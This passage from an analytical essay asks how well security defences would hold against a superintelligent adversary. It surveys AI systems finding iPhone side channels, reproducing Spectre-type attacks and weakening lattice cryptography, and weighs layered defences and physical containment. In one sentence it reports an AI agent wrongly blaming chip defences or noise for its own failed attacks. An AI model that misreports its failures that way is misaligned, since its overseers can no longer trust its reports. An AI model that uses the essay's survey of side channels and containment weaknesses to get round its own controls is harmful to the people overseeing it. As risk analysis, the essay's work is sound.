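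An experiment from outside security illustrates why models stay incomplete. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to make an oscillator from real transistors. One resulting circuit picked up radio waves from a nearby computer instead of generating its own signal, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Nobody had listed the computer as part of the circuit, and the algorithm had no information about radio. It found the effect because it tested designs on real hardware. A simulation that left out radio waves could not have reproduced the effect.

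The premise is weaker for simple systems. A designer can list every register in a small RISC-V core, as the developers of the fence.t instruction did, and a one-way optical link has even fewer parts. Heat, power and sound still connect a simple device to its surroundings, but an adversary has far fewer facts to discover.

### Side channels found by AI

Researchers can now test the claim about capable searchers directly, because AI systems have begun to search for side channels. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, which looks for them on iPhones. Any app may check how much disk space is free or time a small graphics task, and other apps affect the results. A language model proposed measurements of this kind, and a checking stage rejected those that contradicted the documentation or broke Apple's restrictions. The rest had to identify the user's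 activity at least twice as well as chance in a small trial.

Of 80 proposals, 39 passed. They used 24 system interfaces, and no earlier study of iPhones had reported them. With its best selection of channels, SCAgent was 98.1 per cent accurate at identifying which of 100 popular apps was open. With free disk space alone, it was 93.1 per cent accurate. When Xu and colleagues excluded every channel known from earlier studies, it still reached 95.0 per cent, slightly above the 94.1 per cent of the best previous attack, so blocking all the published channels would have achieved very little.

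The eight rounds of proposing and checking cost about $1.76 in model fees at the prices Xu and colleagues give, not counting the phones or data recording. Apple's reviewers approved a test app that could carry out the attacks, although the researchers never released it.

These attacks are new instances of an old class. The accomplice Lampson described in 1973 also learned about another program by timing a shared machine, and Xu and colleagues say that the underlying physical effects need not be new. A general defence, adding enough noise to all the readings, worked better than blocking particular channels. It cut the accuracy of identifying websites from over 96 per cent to about 30 per cent, though it would also affect legitimate apps that need precise readings.

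SCAgent gives only weak evidence that better models find more channels. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the three models tested, found the 39 channels before the search stopped, but GPT-4o found 34 and Grok 3, which is newer than GPT-4o, found only 19.

Two other systems work on processors. One, *ProcReverser*, measures the chip properties that a Spectre attack needs, such as how many return addresses the chip stores. It reached conclusions about 23 of 26 such properties on a commercial RISC-V chip. It did not find a new class of attack or build a new instance of a known one.

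*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used language models to write working versions of Spectre and of a cache attack like Percival's. It produced a successful program in under four minutes for $1.25, but it was reproducing attacks that were already public. In a test on an Arm server chip, a single agent without expert notes failed in all ten attempts. The complete system, which had notes and separate agents for writing and checking, succeeded in seven. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the single agent's failures are weak evidence of what current models can do alone.

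When its program leaked no data, the single agent often blamed the chip's defences or background noise, although the real cause was its own mistake. An AI's failure to break a system may therefore be due more to the AI's mistakes than to the system's security.

### The lattice results of 2026

AI has gone further in mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of 67 million. The model, working as a team of agents, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical. zkSecurity reports that the result was enough to take HAWK out of the competition, and that the model used known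 lattice tricks. The attack is therefore a new instance of a known class. The same model also improved an attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher.

Anthropic's results of November 2026 are harder to classify. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the point nearest to a given position in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. In an unstructured lattice, all the numbers that define the grid are random. ML-KEM, the encryption standard, uses a structured lattice to save space. One list of 256 numbers generates a block of 256 rows, each made by shifting the previous row by one place and changing a sign.

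The most practical attacks ignore this pattern and treat a structured lattice as if it were as hard to break as an unstructured one, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. If *n* is the length of the list and the number of blocks is fixed, the algorithm takes

*n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> steps,

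which eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>. "Eventually" matters a great deal here. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the old attack takes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps and the new one takes *n* to the power 16 log₂ *n*:

| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

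In this example the new attack is slower until *n* reaches several thousand. ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength by adding blocks.

In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers found that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-KEM, a scale they called "galactic". They still expect somebody to improve the attack soon. They advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices."

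Ryan calls this "a new line of attack", and it is the best candidate so far for an attack class discovered by AI. But it differs from most of the cases in this history. Cryptographers had long known that they were assuming the extra structure was harmless, and some had designed unstructured alternatives for that reason. The attacker also stays within the threat model, using only public information and the kind of quantum computer the standard was meant to resist. The result therefore supports the premise about capable searchers but gives little support to the premise about facts outside the threat model.

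| Search | Result | New class or new instance? |
|---|---|---|
| SCAgent | 39 unreported measurements on iPhones | New instances |
| ProcReverser | Properties relevant to Spectre on RISC-V chips | Neither |
| uGen | Working versions of two published attacks | Neither |
| HAWK, July 2026 | Far less work to recover a key | New instance |
| Structured lattices, November 2026 | A quantum attack that scales much better | Probably a new class, against a known assumption |
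| Undisclosed weaknesses, December 2026 | Confirmed to exist | Impossible to judge yet |

Before the AI companies' joint statement, experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). The companies have since confirmed weaknesses in the mathematics, but not how serious they are. On the public evidence, AI finds new instances of known attack classes quickly and cheaply, and has probably found one new class. Nobody has yet reported an AI discovering a new kind of physical or microarchitectural attack comparable to Rowhammer or Spectre.

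### What the defences that held can show

These cases may make defence look more hopeless than it is, because a system had to fail to be included. Full AES has resisted practical attack since its publication in 1998, and the cipher inside Bell's mixer never failed. A fair estimate of how often defences fail must also count such successes.

The objection rules out any failure rate calculated from this history. The argument can survive without one, because it needs only some reason to think that human testing misses things. It also matters who did the testing. Suppose a cipher has survived *T* years of searching, and that before anyone tested it, every rate of discovery was equally likely. The chance that it also survives a new search worth *t* years of the same effort is

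*T* / (*T* + *t*).

For AES, *T* is about 28. Against an adversary that could do the equivalent of 280 more years of searching, its chance of survival would be 28/308, or 9 per cent. That is too pessimistic, because the formula leaves out the possibility that no practical attack exists, which may well be true of AES. But a long record of surviving human attacks is weaker evidence of security against a much stronger searcher.

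Better records of failed searches for attacks would help defenders judge which systems are secure. Anthropic said it found no faster way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the model's search was, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. Separately, CIRG mentions slightly faster ways to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. These follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about hard problems that computer scientists had relied on for decades.

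### Can thought replace experiments?

New attack classes have come from earlier public work and much measurement. Spectre needed a way to read the cache, and Fogh's idea for Meltdown remained unproved until somebody got it to work on a machine. A superintelligence could not deduce a chip's undocumented details from first principles, just as the Sussex algorithm could not have found its radio signal without real transistors.

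This limits an adversary that has no access to hardware like its target's. Experiments on common processors are easy to run, however, because anyone can buy the chip or rent a server that contains it, and a single cache measurement takes well under a microsecond. The adversary can also use the public groundwork that let Prescher build a Meltdown attack in one evening.

Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments, as tests in *ProcReverser* show. A single agent ran an average of 75 test programs per question and got about 18 per cent of its attempts right. Five specialised agents, with a check that the evidence ruled out other explanations, needed about 23 programs and got over 80 per cent right. In one case without the check, the agents saw that memory was faster to read in order and wrongly concluded that the chip was fetching data in advance. They had repeated the same measurement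 three times, when a different one would have settled the question.

The number of experiments fell by more than two-thirds but remained far above zero. An attack on a rare or secret device would still require samples and probably a laboratory, both of which a defender can try to control.

### Access, slow leaks and physical limits

Many of the attacks in this history require a program on the victim's machine, a probe beside it or control of the server, and some leak only a few bits a second. Sending a gigabyte through Guri's heat channel would take more than 100,000 years, and an inventive adversary could not speed it up through motivation alone.

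Instead of stealing a gigabyte of data, the adversary can steal a short key that may unlock it somewhere else. It can also combine attacks, using an ordinary bug or a deceived employee to gain access and an obscure channel to get past the last barrier. These methods work best against computers that strangers share or reach over a network. They are much weaker against a machine in a guarded room whose owner lets nothing in, because the adversary must first find another way in.

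Physics seems to offer firmer protection, since no intelligence can send information faster than a channel's capacity. For a channel of bandwidth *B* with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, Claude Shannon showed that the capacity is

*B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits a second.

Channel capacity limits how fast a signal can leak information, but the limit is often too high to protect a secret. With a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal a million times weaker than the noise, the capacity is still 1.44 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in three minutes. The minimum energy required is also too low to help, since a receiver at room temperature needs at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. In principle, a billionth of a watt of received power could carry some 350 billion bits a second, far more than any attack in this history achieved.

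Physical limits are more useful when a defender applies them to many possible signals at once. A good metal enclosure weakens radio signals over a wide range of frequencies, including ones nobody has thought of using. The defender then has to limit sound, heat and signals on every cable just as broadly, and measure the result. Bell's engineers did roughly this for their mixer in 1943, and the Signal Corps rejected it as impractical.

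### Three conclusions of rising strength

People draw three different conclusions from this history: that complex systems contain unknown holes, that any given defence will fail, and that all defences will fail. The probabilities of these can differ greatly. Suppose an organisation has ten defences, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of containing a hole that the adversary can find and use. The chance that at least one fails is 97 per cent, the chance that a particular one fails is 30 per cent, and the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million.

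Real defences are not independent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single discovery, such as a flaw in a processor they share, defeats all ten, the chance of all ten failing is at least 5 per cent. Most of the risk of total failure then comes from what the defences have in common. The risk also depends on how the defences are arranged, because an adversary has to defeat all ten if they are layered but only the weakest if each guards a separate way in.

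The record gives strong reason to expect unknown holes. New attack classes have appeared in unrelated technologies over eighty years, defences against Spectre were still failing eight years after its announcement, and a cheap search with SCAgent found dozens of channels in a phone that researchers had already studied. Better AI search strengthens this conclusion, even if AI never discovers a new attack class.

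A planner should assume that a superintelligent adversary can get past a barrier between programs on a shared commercial processor, a secret Rowhammer tracker or any filter that works from a list of known channels, because people have already defeated defences of all these kinds. The record gives much less reason to expect failure from full AES, a truly random one-time tape or a well-made optical link, each of which relies on a few clear assumptions. Blinding and strict constant-time code also stopped attacks that nobody had described when these defences were proposed. But humans did nearly all the testing, so even these successes are only moderate evidence that the defences would hold against a much stronger adversary.

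The record does not support expecting all defence to fail. For that to happen, the adversary would have to defeat every layer before anyone noticed and leave the defenders unable to recover. In the past, defenders usually lost a secret or a product and then repaired or replaced it, as pay-television companies did with their cards. Sometimes the replacement was already under way. When Whitehouse confirmed the new threat to encryption in December 2026, about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, Martin reports, because people had prepared for quantum computers.

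The record doesn't rule out total failure, because no defender in it faced a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humanity would lose to one, but the history of security alone isn't enough to support that prediction. They also rely on claims about what such an AI would want, how fast it would gain power and whether people would get a second chance.
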